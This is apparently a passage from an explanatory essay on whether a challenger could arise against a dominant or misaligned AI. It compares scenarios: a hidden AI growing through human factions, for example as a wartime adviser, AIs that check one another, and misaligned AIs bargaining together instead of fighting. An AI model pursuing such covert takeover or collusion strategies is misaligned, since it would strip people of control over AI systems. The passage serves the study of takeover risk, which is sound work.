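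| The AI is hidden and has limited means | Most of the world's resources | Small expeditions that conquered empires |
| Several AIs check one another | Protection from, or trade with, one of the AIs | Rivalry among great powers |

If an AI had full control, a challenger could exist only if the AI overlooked it, allowed it or split into factions. One of KatjaGrace's readers thought that small AIs could survive in niches, as other species live alongside humans. Another replied that a dominant AI wouldn't need to eliminate them, because it could watch them and step in only when one became too powerful. They might then survive indefinitely without catching up. History offers little guidance, since no state has ruled the whole world. Bostrom's definition of a singleton excludes a government that controls all of Earth if independent space colonies are within reach. No such colonies exist, so for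 a challenger to arise in one, somebody would have to found it before the AI could stop them.

History is most informative where armed rivals remain outside the AI's control. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if its military capability leapt ahead very rapidly and it could overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If its capability improved gradually, other states could keep up with projects of their own or intervene in time.

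An AI that had taken over one country would face the same obstacles. Other states could also protect a challenger's laboratories, so this would probably be a challenger's best chance against an openly hostile incumbent. But those states might rush, and Katzke and Futerman think a race makes states more likely to build superintelligence before they can control it. The result here could be a second misaligned AI.

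A hidden AI with limited means isn't really entrenched yet. It can't attack rivals openly without revealing itself. Its opponents have far more computers, so they could train aligned systems that overtake it. But it might grow by using other people's resources. KatjaGrace's readers compared this to the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, which began with a few hundred soldiers. Some objected that the Spanish owed much of their success to European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also work through human factions, perhaps as an adviser to one side in a war. The analogy is suggestive, but the Aztecs knew that the Spanish had arrived, whereas people who didn't know about a hidden AI might see no reason to hurry.

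A newcomer would have more room to catch up if several AIs checked one another. In KatjaGrace's guide, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro describes a society of humans and AIs under a shared constitution, in which the AIs watch one another because humans would be too slow. He said in 2007 that thinking about this had barely begun. KatjaGrace adds that even an AI program more capable than all of humanity might have no decisive advantage if many different people controlled its copies. Governments could try to arrange this in advance. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries.

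Rivalry among established AIs might not protect an aligned newcomer. If all the established AIs were misaligned, they might bargain with one another rather than fight a war that let someone else rise. The Soviet Union would not join the United States against China's nuclear programme, but in 1968 the two countries signed a treaty under which most other countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons.
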